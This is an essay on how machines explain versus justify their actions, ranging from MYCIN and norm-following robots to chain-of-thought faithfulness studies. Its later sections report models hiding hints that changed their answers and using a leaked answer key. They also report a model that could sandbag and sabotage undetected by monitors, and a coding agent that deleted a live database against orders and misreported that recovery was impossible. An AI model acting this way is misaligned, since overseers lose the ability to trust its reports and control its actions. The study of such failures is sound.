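MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, was an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge in the form of rules. It asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection and then recommended antibiotics. The doctor could type WHY in reply to a question. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how the program then looked up which rule needed the answer and which goal that rule served.

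In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. When the doctor typed WHY again, it printed that this would help determine whether the patient had received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, it printed that knowing about the steroids would help identify the bacteria causing his meningitis. Each answer gives the goal behind the previous one, like the answers of Anscombe's man at the pump.

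This facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, one of the programmers had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team thought that displaying it in English would give doctors "a partial justification" of the question. Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under 8, because the drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN didn't contain this reason because it could apply the rule without it. But a doctor needs the reason to see that the rule should be broken for a seven-year-old with a deadly infection that no other available drug will treat, since the child's life matters more than the teeth.

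Some of what MYCIN did had no rationale to record. It tried rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them, and this was often the real reason it asked one question before another.

Other parts of the program hid judgements about what mattered. MYCIN attached a number called a *certainty factor* to each conclusion, such as 0.4 for the hypothesis that *E. coli* was causing the infection. Clancey explains that in causal rules this number generally combined the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment. So a doctor who saw a high number couldn't tell whether the disease was likely or dangerous to miss.

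Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tried to recover the missing rationale. He worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing a patient's dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. He compares programs that can't give such reasons to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

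He solved this by having a second program write the advice program and record how it did so. This automatic programmer refined abstract goals into detailed steps, using two separate bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contained facts, such as that high blood calcium, like digitalis, makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The *domain principles* contained methods, such as checking for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and lowering the dose if it is present. If a doctor asked why the program wanted to know the calcium level, XPLAIN could use the record to trace the question back to the method and the fact behind it.

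Swartout uses "justification" to mean an explanation of why a program's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field. That is more than MYCIN offered, but it is still mainly means-end reasoning. It shows that a lower dose helps to treat the heart without poisoning the patient, and it assumes that this is worth doing. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption in the case of digitalis, but XPLAIN would have recorded how it applied a bad principle just as thoroughly.

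Clancey came to a similar view of his own work. He had used "explain" and "justify" interchangeably, and by both he meant making a rule clear more than vindicating it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that in the 1970s his group saw a rule's rationale as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he saw it as an after-the-fact account of the design, which helps people interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it correct.

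### Langley's three kinds of agency

Expert systems mostly gave advice on one decision at a time. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, wanted agents that could act for long periods and account for themselves afterwards, like a robot that answers its commander's questions after a military mission. Such an agent must explain why it preferred its plan to the alternatives, report what it did at whatever level of detail people want, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It must do all this in familiar terms, such as beliefs and goals. This requires it to record its choices and the reasons for them as it makes them.

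Langley's 2019 paper, which contains the story of the hospital drive, adds norms and defines three kinds of agency:

- *Explainable agency:* The system can give the reasons for its activities on request.
- *Normative agency:* The system follows the norms of its society as far as possible.
- *Justified agency:* The system follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

Langley wants an explanation to show why the agent actually acted as it did. He therefore rejects post hoc rationalizations, however plausible, and rules out opaque policies learned from large amounts of data.

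His hypothesis is that any system with explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency. This is not true by definition. For example, engineers could fit a self-driving car with a device that keeps it below the speed limit, but give its route planner no information about the device. The car would follow the norm and could give reasons for its choice of route, but none of those reasons would involve the speed limit.

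Langley bases the hypothesis on the idea that designers can store norms in the same way as goals. Planning programs already handle *trajectory goals*, conditions that have to hold throughout a plan and not just at the end. "Stay out of private rooms" and "keep the battery above 10%" can both be conditions of this kind. If a robot can report that it took a longer route to save its battery, it should be able to report in the same way that it took one to avoid a private room. People give such explanations too, as when a pedestrian says that he took a longer route to avoid walking on a neighbour's lawn. When norms conflict, the agent can give each a numerical value and choose the plan with the best total.

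Langley proposes to test the hypothesis by extending an existing agent to explain its actions and to follow norms, then checking whether it gives acceptable explanations in terms of norms. He allows that it might not, because norms may differ from ordinary goals or questions about them may need new kinds of answer. His ultimate test is whether self-driving cars can defend themselves in civil suits and military robots can win courts martial.

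### A shopping robot and its rules

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, set out to put Langley's idea of justified agency into practice. In their example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one of them, but it could walk out with the other without paying. Its two rules are in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. For each object *o* in the store, they are:

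1. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)), or "never leave the store holding *o* if you haven't bought it".
2. F (leave ∧ holding(*o*)), or "eventually leave the store holding *o*".

The first rule is a norm against stealing, and the second expresses what the customer wants. The program treats both as rules with a penalty for breaking them, and counts one violation for each object involved. The first rule has a higher priority, so stealing even one object is worse than failing to get however many objects the customer wants. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves without the watch, which breaks the second rule once.

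Someone then asks the robot why it didn't leave the store with everything. The program works out an answer as follows.

1. It checks that the question is based on a true assumption. The robot did leave without the watch, so it is. If the person had asked why the robot didn't buy anything, it would have replied that it bought the glasses.
2. It looks for a possible sequence of actions in which the robot leaves with everything. There is one, which is to pick up both objects, pay for the watch and leave. If there were none, the robot would answer that this was impossible, as it does when someone asks why it didn't *buy* everything.
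3. It works out which rules each sequence breaks. What the robot actually did breaks the second rule for the watch, and the alternative breaks the first rule for the glasses.
4. It compares these violations. The first rule has priority, so the robot answers that it could have left with everything, but that this would have broken more important rules.

If the person asks further questions, the robot describes the alternative and says that leaving with glasses it hasn't bought is worse than leaving without the watch. This explanation matches how the robot decided, because the program uses the same rules and priorities to choose actions and to explain them. When someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. The watch would have done just as well, so the robot had no particular reason to choose the glasses.

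But the robot's use of "worse" reflects only the priorities that the researchers gave its rules. If they had given the second rule priority instead, the robot would have paid for one object and stolen the other. If someone asked why it had left with something it hadn't bought, it would have answered that it could have avoided doing so, but that this would have broken more important rules. The program would have worked out this answer by the same four steps.

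Kasenberg and colleagues also assume that the robot always acts in the best way its rules allow, so the program doesn't consider whether an alternative was better. The robot can admit that it broke a rule, but it can't conclude that it should have acted differently.

### Broken commitments

*Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) proposes a logic that distinguishes explaining an action from justifying it, which the shopping robot doesn't do. In this logic, *t* : F means that *t* justifies F, and *t* ◁ F means that *t* explains F. In one example, a firm fails to deliver an order on time because its own supplier hasn't sent the parts. The supplier's delay helps the customer understand what went wrong, but it may not justify the firm's failure, for instance if the firm had no contract with the supplier or hadn't paid for the parts.

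In this logic, the justifications are mainly *commitments*. C(x, y, Q, P) means that x is committed to y to bring about P if Q is true. Laws and requests can take this form too, so a shopkeeper who refuses to sell cigarettes to a child can justify his refusal by citing the law. Letia and Groza represent a goal as an agent's commitment to itself, and use such commitments to explain actions but not to justify them. For example, Tom's wish to study for an exam explains to his friend Jim why he won't join the party, but doesn't justify his absence. This resembles the strong thesis, that having a goal adds no reason at all, but Letia and Groza build it into their patterns of argument without arguing for it.

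Their logic also has a rule for combining steps:

- If *s* : (F → G) and *t* : F, then (*s*·*t*) : G.
- If *s* : (F → G) and *t* ◁ F, then (*s*·*t*) ◁ G.

If *s* justifies the step from F to G and *t* justifies F, then together they justify G. But if either *s* or *t* only explains, then together they only explain G. So a chain of reasons justifies its conclusion only if every reason in it justifies.

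This rule seems too strict. Suppose the contract lets the firm deliver late if a flood closes the road, and a flood does close it. Heavy rain explains the flood, but no commitment justifies it. According to the rule, we have explained the late delivery without justifying it, although the contract plainly allows the delay.

Letia and Groza could reply that evidence of the flood justifies the claim that the road is closed. They allow something similar when a traveller's Swiss passport justifies the claim that he isn't an EU citizen. But evidence of a flood justifies *believing* that the road is closed, which is different from justifying an action. The two are easy to confuse because Letia and Groza adapted their logic from a logic of knowledge, in which *t* : F means that F is known for the reason *t*.

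Commitments are also an unreliable sign that an act is justified. A hired killer has a commitment to his client, and C(killer, client, payment, death) has the same form as any honest contract. Letia and Groza provide critical questions for challenging such arguments. For requests, they add the question of whether the request is legitimate, but their logic doesn't include the norms needed to answer it. The logic is most useful for detecting when someone has offered an explanation where we wanted a justification, as the firm did when it blamed its supplier.

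### Rewards and reasons

Many artificial agents don't start with rules like these. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a *policy*, which determines what it does in each situation. The aim is a policy that earns the most reward over time. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that an agent trained in the usual way, with people giving feedback on its behaviour, can't offer any real justification for its decisions, only the uninformative "it maximized the reward". If the training has worked, this is true of everything the agent does, so we learn nothing from it about any particular action.

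Knoks and Slavkovik ask which parts of a learning agent we can describe in normative terms. They distinguish four families of terms and conclude that different families fit different parts.

| Family of terms | Examples | Do they fit actions and policies? | Do they fit rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required | Yes | No |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better | Yes | Yes |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate | Yes | No |
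| Reasons | reason for, reason against | No | Yes |

Relative to a given set of rewards, an action is right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward. We can think of a positive reward as a reason for an action and a negative one as a reason against it. But a reward itself can't be right or wrong, because rightness, unlike reward, doesn't come in degrees.

Even this comparison is imperfect, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out. The reasons for and against an action are usually of different kinds, like the pleasure of a cigarette and the harm it does, whereas a standard learning agent receives a single number for each action. If its designers added the pleasure and the harm into that number, the agent can't report how much each contributed.

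Knoks and Slavkovik recommend giving morality a separate reward function from the agent's task. They criticize a 2019 experiment in which Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The rewards behind its supposedly ethical policy mixed points from the game with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that combining the two leaves no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral or immoral.

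Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the work of Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give each value its own reward function and rank the values. But the ranking is the same in every situation, and Knoks and Slavkovik object that a moral consideration can matter more in some situations than in others. Keeping a promise to meet a friend matters less than saving a drowning child, but it might well matter more than buying the child an ice cream.

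In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues put moral reasons in a separate component instead of in the reward. The component has rules that link morally relevant facts to kinds of action. One rule might be that a person's drowning is a reason to rescue her. The component uses a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty to determine which actions are permissible, and it blocks the rest, a kind of filter that researchers call a *shield*. The agent then maximizes its reward using only the permitted actions, so no reward, however large, can make it do something the shield forbids. If asked why it abandoned a delivery to rescue someone, the agent could mention that she was drowning and not just its reward.

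The agent can also learn its reasons from people who give feedback on particular cases. Dargasz went on to build such an agent, and argues in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) that it doesn't need a complete moral theory, because people can make ethical decisions by appealing to reasons without having such a theory. Knoks and Slavkovik give this some support with the example that utilitarians and Kantians can both explain why it is right to give to Doctors Without Borders by the fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor.

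Baum, Dargasz and colleagues find it intuitively convincing that an agent acting on the reasons in their example has good reasons for its moral decisions. This is plausible because the reasons in the example are good. If the people giving feedback had taught the agent that delivering a parcel on time matters more than saving a drowning woman, it would have applied that ranking in the same way.

### Two routes through a building

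Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building. Delivering the parcel earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 1 point. The robot can take 4 steps through somebody's private room or 7 steps along the corridor. Its designers add a penalty for trespassing.

| Route | Steps | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 5 | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the private room | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
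| Detour | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a penalty of 5, the robot takes the detour, which scores 3 instead of 1. With a penalty of 2, it goes through the room, which scores 4 instead of 3. In both cases it can truthfully explain its choice in the same way, by saying that the route scored higher and showing how the scores add up. Neither calculation shows which penalty is right. The woman whose room it is may think that nobody should walk through it to save three steps. The designer who chose 2 thought otherwise, and the robot can't give a reason for either view.

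If the penalty is *p*, the robot goes through the room when 10 − 4 − *p* is greater than 10 − 7, which means when *p* is less than 3. The value of the goal appears on both sides and cancels out, so the robot takes the same route whether it is delivering a newspaper or insulin. Designers could change this by subtracting more for each step when the parcel is urgent. But as it stands, the calculation ignores how important the delivery is, which matters to whether the trespass is proportionate.

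The calculation also weighs the norm against the length of the detour, so with a penalty of 5, the robot would still go through the room if the detour were more than 5 steps longer. A shield that blocked the room would prevent this, but it would also keep the robot out in an emergency, unless the shield's rules included a stronger reason to go in.

If the designers followed Knoks and Slavkovik, they would count the trespass separately from the steps. The detour would then be morally better whether the penalty was 5 or 2, and we could say that the robot does something morally worse by going through the room to save three steps. This is an improvement, because comparing totals of 4 and 3 doesn't show that trade-off.

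But a moral reward function can reward anything. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem, "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one version of the facts, killing three people earns the highest moral reward. They conclude that killing them is morally best within this set-up, but add that the moral theory in the example is very odd. We need a standard from outside the set-up to see that it is odd. In the terms used earlier, a reward function is formally normative, since an agent can comply with it or not, but this doesn't give it authority.

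Some researchers treat a plan's high total value as a justification for violating norms. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a program that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital adds 25 to a plan's total, and organizing a camp for survivors adds 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock subtracts 5, and continuing to distribute water after someone detects poison in it subtracts 10. The program chooses the plan with the highest total, and Shams and colleagues say that this "justifies the occasional violation of norms".

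Suppose the hospital can't run unless the water keeps flowing, and the camp isn't possible. The plan that keeps distributing the water scores 25 − 10 = 15, so the program recommends it. The score explains the recommendation, but to justify it we would need to know how much poison is in the water, who will drink it, and whether a penalty of 10 is anywhere near large enough for giving it to them.

### Whether storing norms as goals is enough

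The robot with a penalty of 5 seems to support Langley's hypothesis. It follows the norm against trespassing and can explain its detour by citing that norm, so it has all three kinds of agency. The robot with a penalty of 2 doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it arguably lacks normative agency. It could easily have stayed out of the room, but it went in to save three steps. Langley allows agents to break one norm for the sake of another, but saving steps isn't a norm.

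A better test is to ask the first robot to defend its norm. It can explain that it took the detour to avoid a private room, but if we ask why it should avoid private rooms, it can only repeat the rule and the penalty. When we explain an action by a goal, we can often stop once we know what the agent was after. But someone who questions a norm wants reasons for it, and storing the norm as a goal doesn't record them. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was also stored without its justification. So if justified agency includes being able to defend the norms one follows, explainable and normative agency don't guarantee it.

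Society's norms may also be bad. A machine in 1850 that returned people to slavery, and cited the Fugitive Slave Act when anyone asked why, would have had justified agency by Langley's definition. An agent can therefore have justified agency in his sense even when its actions cannot be justified. This is no objection to his hypothesis, which is about justified agency as he defines it.

The best reply on Langley's behalf is that he asks of machines only what we ask of each other. Most people who take a detour to avoid a private room couldn't say much to defend privacy or property. Clancey reports that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. If we accept "it's somebody's private room" as a justification from a person, we should accept it from a robot too.

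Designers could also store more than the penalty, as Swartout did for digitalis. They could record that the rule protects the privacy of the woman who lives there, and how they weighed her privacy against a few steps. Avoiding the room would then be a means to protecting her privacy, and the robot could report this as it reports any other step in its plan, though it would eventually run out of answers, as people do.

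This reply succeeds if the hypothesis is about whether an agent can *offer* justifications, because a robot with a fuller record can answer the harder question without special machinery. But the designer who chose a penalty of 2 could store a rationale too, perhaps that residents want their parcels quickly and don't mind a robot passing through. Whether that rationale is good depends on the residents, and the robot's ability to recite it doesn't make it better. If the robot reports its penalty and the rationale, the woman gains a definite claim that she can dispute with the designer.

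Another possibility is to let agents challenge one another's norms. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) describes simulated agents that decide whether to let their owners' phones ring. Suppose Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting. Her agent lets the phone ring and cites the norms of taking urgent calls and taking calls from family. Charlie's agent recognizes only the first. If it gives that norm more weight than the norm of silence in meetings, it accepts the explanation. Otherwise it penalizes Alice's agent, which then adjusts the weights of its norms. These weights respond to the agents of people whom the noise affects, whereas the designer alone set the penalty for trespass.

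Agrawal and colleagues found that agents considered each other's behaviour more acceptable when it was explained. In a society where agents cared equally about everyone's payoffs, those affected by an action judged that it complied with the norms about 89% of the time when agents gave explanations, and about 56% of the time when they didn't. But the norm that spread when agents gave explanations was to let the phone ring for every call.

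The researchers' assumptions about payoffs help explain this. A phone that rang in a library normally gave a neighbour a payoff of −1, but if the neighbour's agent accepted the explanation, the payoff was +1, although the phone was just as loud. The simulation therefore rewards agents for accepting explanations, whether or not the explanations give the neighbours a good reason to put up with the noise.

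## How true and how persuasive machines' accounts of their actions are

A suitable account can make people more tolerant of what a machine has done, even without the rewards that Agrawal and colleagues gave their simulated agents for accepting explanations. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Phillips and Malle (2025) report three experiments with 3,596 participants on robots that violated one norm to uphold another. They compared explanations of why the robot acted with justifications, which also named the norms and values that its action upheld.

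In an invented example, a care robot promises to keep a patient's secrets but tells his daughter that he has stopped taking his heart pills. The robot could explain this to the patient by saying "I told her so that she would remind you," or try to justify it by saying "I told her because your life matters more than my promise."

Phillips and Malle found that justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robots' perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. They conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. This seems reasonable, since the patient may still think the robot should have kept quiet, but if its account is true, he has learned that it gives promises some weight.

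Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Trust violations due to error or choice*, compared an excuse with an account that cites a goal. After a hazard, a human or robotic partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. The excuse restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the goal-based account restored trust only in its ability. Participants apparently accepted that the partner knew how to reach its goal, but this didn't reassure them about its concern for others or its principles. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

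The partner that put the mission first named a goal and ranked it above safety, much as the hospital driver ranked his friend's life above the traffic laws. So stating a priority may not restore trust if listeners think it is the wrong one.

Other experiments found that a robot's stated reasons made little difference. In Banks and Koban's *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways, for example as good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, the explanation had no significant effect on their moral judgements or their trust. When the robot was in the room, the effects were small, though people held it less responsible for some behaviour if it appealed to what is normal. Perhaps people disapproved less of ambiguous behaviour to begin with, so a justification had less effect.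 Naming a norm may not always restore trust.

### Advice with and without an argument

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023), Momen, de Visser and colleagues asked participants to question Delphi, a program trained to answer moral questions, and judge whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. Some questioned it through a humanlike robot and others through a web page. Participants rated Delphi highly on both counts but found it lacking because it couldn't justify its verdicts, and they had little intention of relying on such a program in future.

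However, people may follow moral advice whether or not it comes with a justification. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, when it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. The researchers removed the argument for the advice for some participants, and told some that the advice came from a "moral advisor" rather than ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage who then judged that pushing the stranger was right.

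| Supposed source | Advised to push, with argument | Advised to push, no argument | Advised not to push, with argument | Advised not to push, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect, but adding an argument had no statistically significant effect in any of the four comparisons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma want a way out and will take any advice that offers one.

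The argument may still have made participants more comfortable with their judgements. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 on average when it included an argument and 3.49 when it didn't. They also found the advice more plausible than did participants who thought a moral advisor had given it, even though they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. Krügel and colleagues think this fits with people afterwards rationalizing their decision to follow the advice.

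Only Delphi's users seemed to mind the lack of reasons, perhaps because they were assessing an adviser, while the participants in the trolley experiment had a hard question to answer. The trust experiments differ from both because the robot had already acted and was defending itself.

None of these effects requires the account to be true. ChatGPT's advice moved people strongly in opposite directions, and the two pieces of advice can't both have been right. Suppose the care robot's software reports every missed dose to a relative, whatever the patient's condition. The robot could still tell the patient that his life mattered more than its promise. If he couldn't inspect the software, he would trust the robot as much as if it had weighed his life against the promise.

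### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, but they may leave out other influences. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reports what produced the output.

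A faithful account gives the real explanation for an action, which may not justify it. If a model writes that it chose B because B was in a stolen answer key, its account may be faithful. If it chose B only because of the key but writes out a sound proof that the answer is B, it has justified the answer without explaining its choice. The choice blindness experiments showed that people also give accounts like this.

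The usual test of faithfulness plants a hint:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, they infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

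Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models whose developers have released their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. The other five added text to the question and changed 10,276 of the models' answers. Young used two tests of whether a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. The second, looser test accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

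| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, on the looser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

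When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that it relied on his opinion in only about half the cases. In the other cases, a model might have noted the opinion and then argued for the same answer as if the argument alone had led to it. A reader of such an account learns that the model saw the hint but not that the hint changed its answer.

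Models were most open about the hint that involved wrongdoing. When they wrote that they were using an answer from a key somebody had accessed without authorization, they explained their choice correctly but did not justify it.

By Claude's judgements, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 2025 score, but this doesn't show that it had become more honest. Young points out that his hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

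The models acknowledged the hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this suggests that models recognize the influence of hints and then suppress it. That conclusion seems too strong, because he had asked the models to select an answer, not to say what had influenced them. But a user who sees only the answer doesn't find out about the hint.

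We can estimate how much a reader learns when the reasoning doesn't acknowledge a hint. Suppose that a hint changes a model's answer 30% of the time, and that the model never credits a hint that made no difference. At Young's average rate of acknowledgement, 69.7%, the reasoning leaves out 30.3% of real influences. The probability that the hint changed the answer, given that the reasoning doesn't acknowledge it, is then

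(0.3 × 0.303) / (0.3 × 0.303 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11.

So the missing acknowledgement lowers the probability from 30% to about 11%. For the most faithful model it falls to about 4%, and for the least faithful to about 21%. If a model never mentions hints, the missing acknowledgement is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 30%.

### What the hint test can miss

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider C first and find a real argument for it. If that argument produced the answer, the reasoning would be incomplete but not false. Newell and Shanks made a similar objection to the stockings experiment. The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a rationalization, but an incomplete account can still mislead a reader who needs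 to know whether a suggestion affected the result.

Omissions may also depend on how easy the answer is to defend in other ways. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a helpful hint leads to a correct answer, which the model can defend with a good argument that doesn't mention the hint. Similarly, if the applicant whose accent the manager disliked really did lack experience, the manager could defend the decision without mentioning the accent.

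Some researchers look inside the model instead of comparing its answers. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity in a model's successive layers into words at each step of its reasoning. They then train a second program to detect, from patterns in these translations, where the stated reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method works across different datasets and kinds of model. The method doesn't rely on the model's own account, but the translations are also accounts of what happened, and researchers need to check them too.

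### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful for safety. Developers use automatic monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, and they call reasoning *monitorable* if it lets them detect such signs. Reasoning that leaves out a great deal may still reveal a plan to sabotage something. But reasoning can also omit the one fact needed to detect misconduct, even if everything it states is accurate.

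When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's longer technical document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

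OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring people, but for that reason its admission that monitorability fell is more credible.

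Astra uses *looped Transformers*, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further and produce models whose reasoning steps nobody could read, though they didn't think it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If a model's reasoning were unreadable, people could still ask it afterwards why it had acted, but they would have no chain of thought to compare with its answer.

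### An agent questioned after deleting a database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He questioned the agent and posted its replies online.

| What the agent wrote | Kind of statement | Whether anyone could check it |
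|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the database without permission and against his instructions. | Admission | Yes, from the instructions and the record of its commands |
| Its database queries had returned nothing. | Part of an explanation | Yes, but not whether this led to the deletion |
| It had "panicked". | Excuse | Not from the record |
| He couldn't restore the data. | A claim about the damage | Yes, and it was false |

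An admission accepts that the act was wrong and does not defend it. We can tell that the agent's admission was accurate without knowing anything about how the agent works internally, because the instructions and the commands were on record.

The agent's claim that it panicked is a possible excuse, since a person who panics may be less to blame for what she does. But the agent made the claim after the event, and it had learned to write from text by people, who often say that they panicked. To show that something like panic caused the deletion, we would need evidence from inside the model, or from repeated trials in which the queries sometimes returned nothing and sometimes worked normally.

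An agent may also confess to an angry user regardless of what caused its action. Young cites research in which AI assistants consistently shifted their answers toward those that users suggested. If the agent would have agreed in any case that it had shown terrible judgement, its agreement is weak evidence of how it came to delete the database.

None of the four statements is a justification. To justify the deletion, the agent would have needed to cite something more important than Lemkin's instruction, for example that the database was leaking customers' private details and deleting it was the only way to stop the leak. That would have been a good reason only if it were true, and the agent would still have had to explain why it couldn't ask him first.

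Lemkin recovered his data by a method that the agent had told him wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change addressed a cause that the agent left out when it talked of panic, which was that it had been able to delete live data.

Outside investigators can also explain what agents did without justifying it. For example, the evaluation organization METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how a test was scoring them.

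### Citing a published code

Developers now publish norms for their models, so a model can cite a norm as well as its goal when it accounts for an action. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the businesses that build products with its models, then instructions from users. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on giving reasons for the conduct it asks for. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

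Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, and a customer asks for help with his homework. The chatbot refuses and cites the rule that a business's instructions outrank a user's. Citing the rule gives the customer more than "I was trying to follow my instructions" would, because he can look up the rule and check whether it covers his case and whether the chatbot has left out an exception.

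When a shop's chatbot refuses to help with homework and cites the shop's instruction, the user can't tell from the citation whether the instruction caused the refusal. The chatbot might have refused because its training made it avoid homework, and then cited the instruction because it fitted. The shop could test this by removing the instruction and asking the same question again. If the chatbot still refused, the instruction probably wasn't the reason.

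Even when a model faithfully cites the norm behind its action, this shows only that the norm applies to the model. Ranking the shop's instructions above the customer's seems a good enough reason for its chatbot to refuse homework, since a shop may decide what its chatbot is for. But if the shop told the chatbot to hide the fact that a heater had caught fire in several homes, the ranking alone would favour obeying without justifying it. A developer can require a model to follow a norm, but this does not give the developer authority to decide what customers must put up with.

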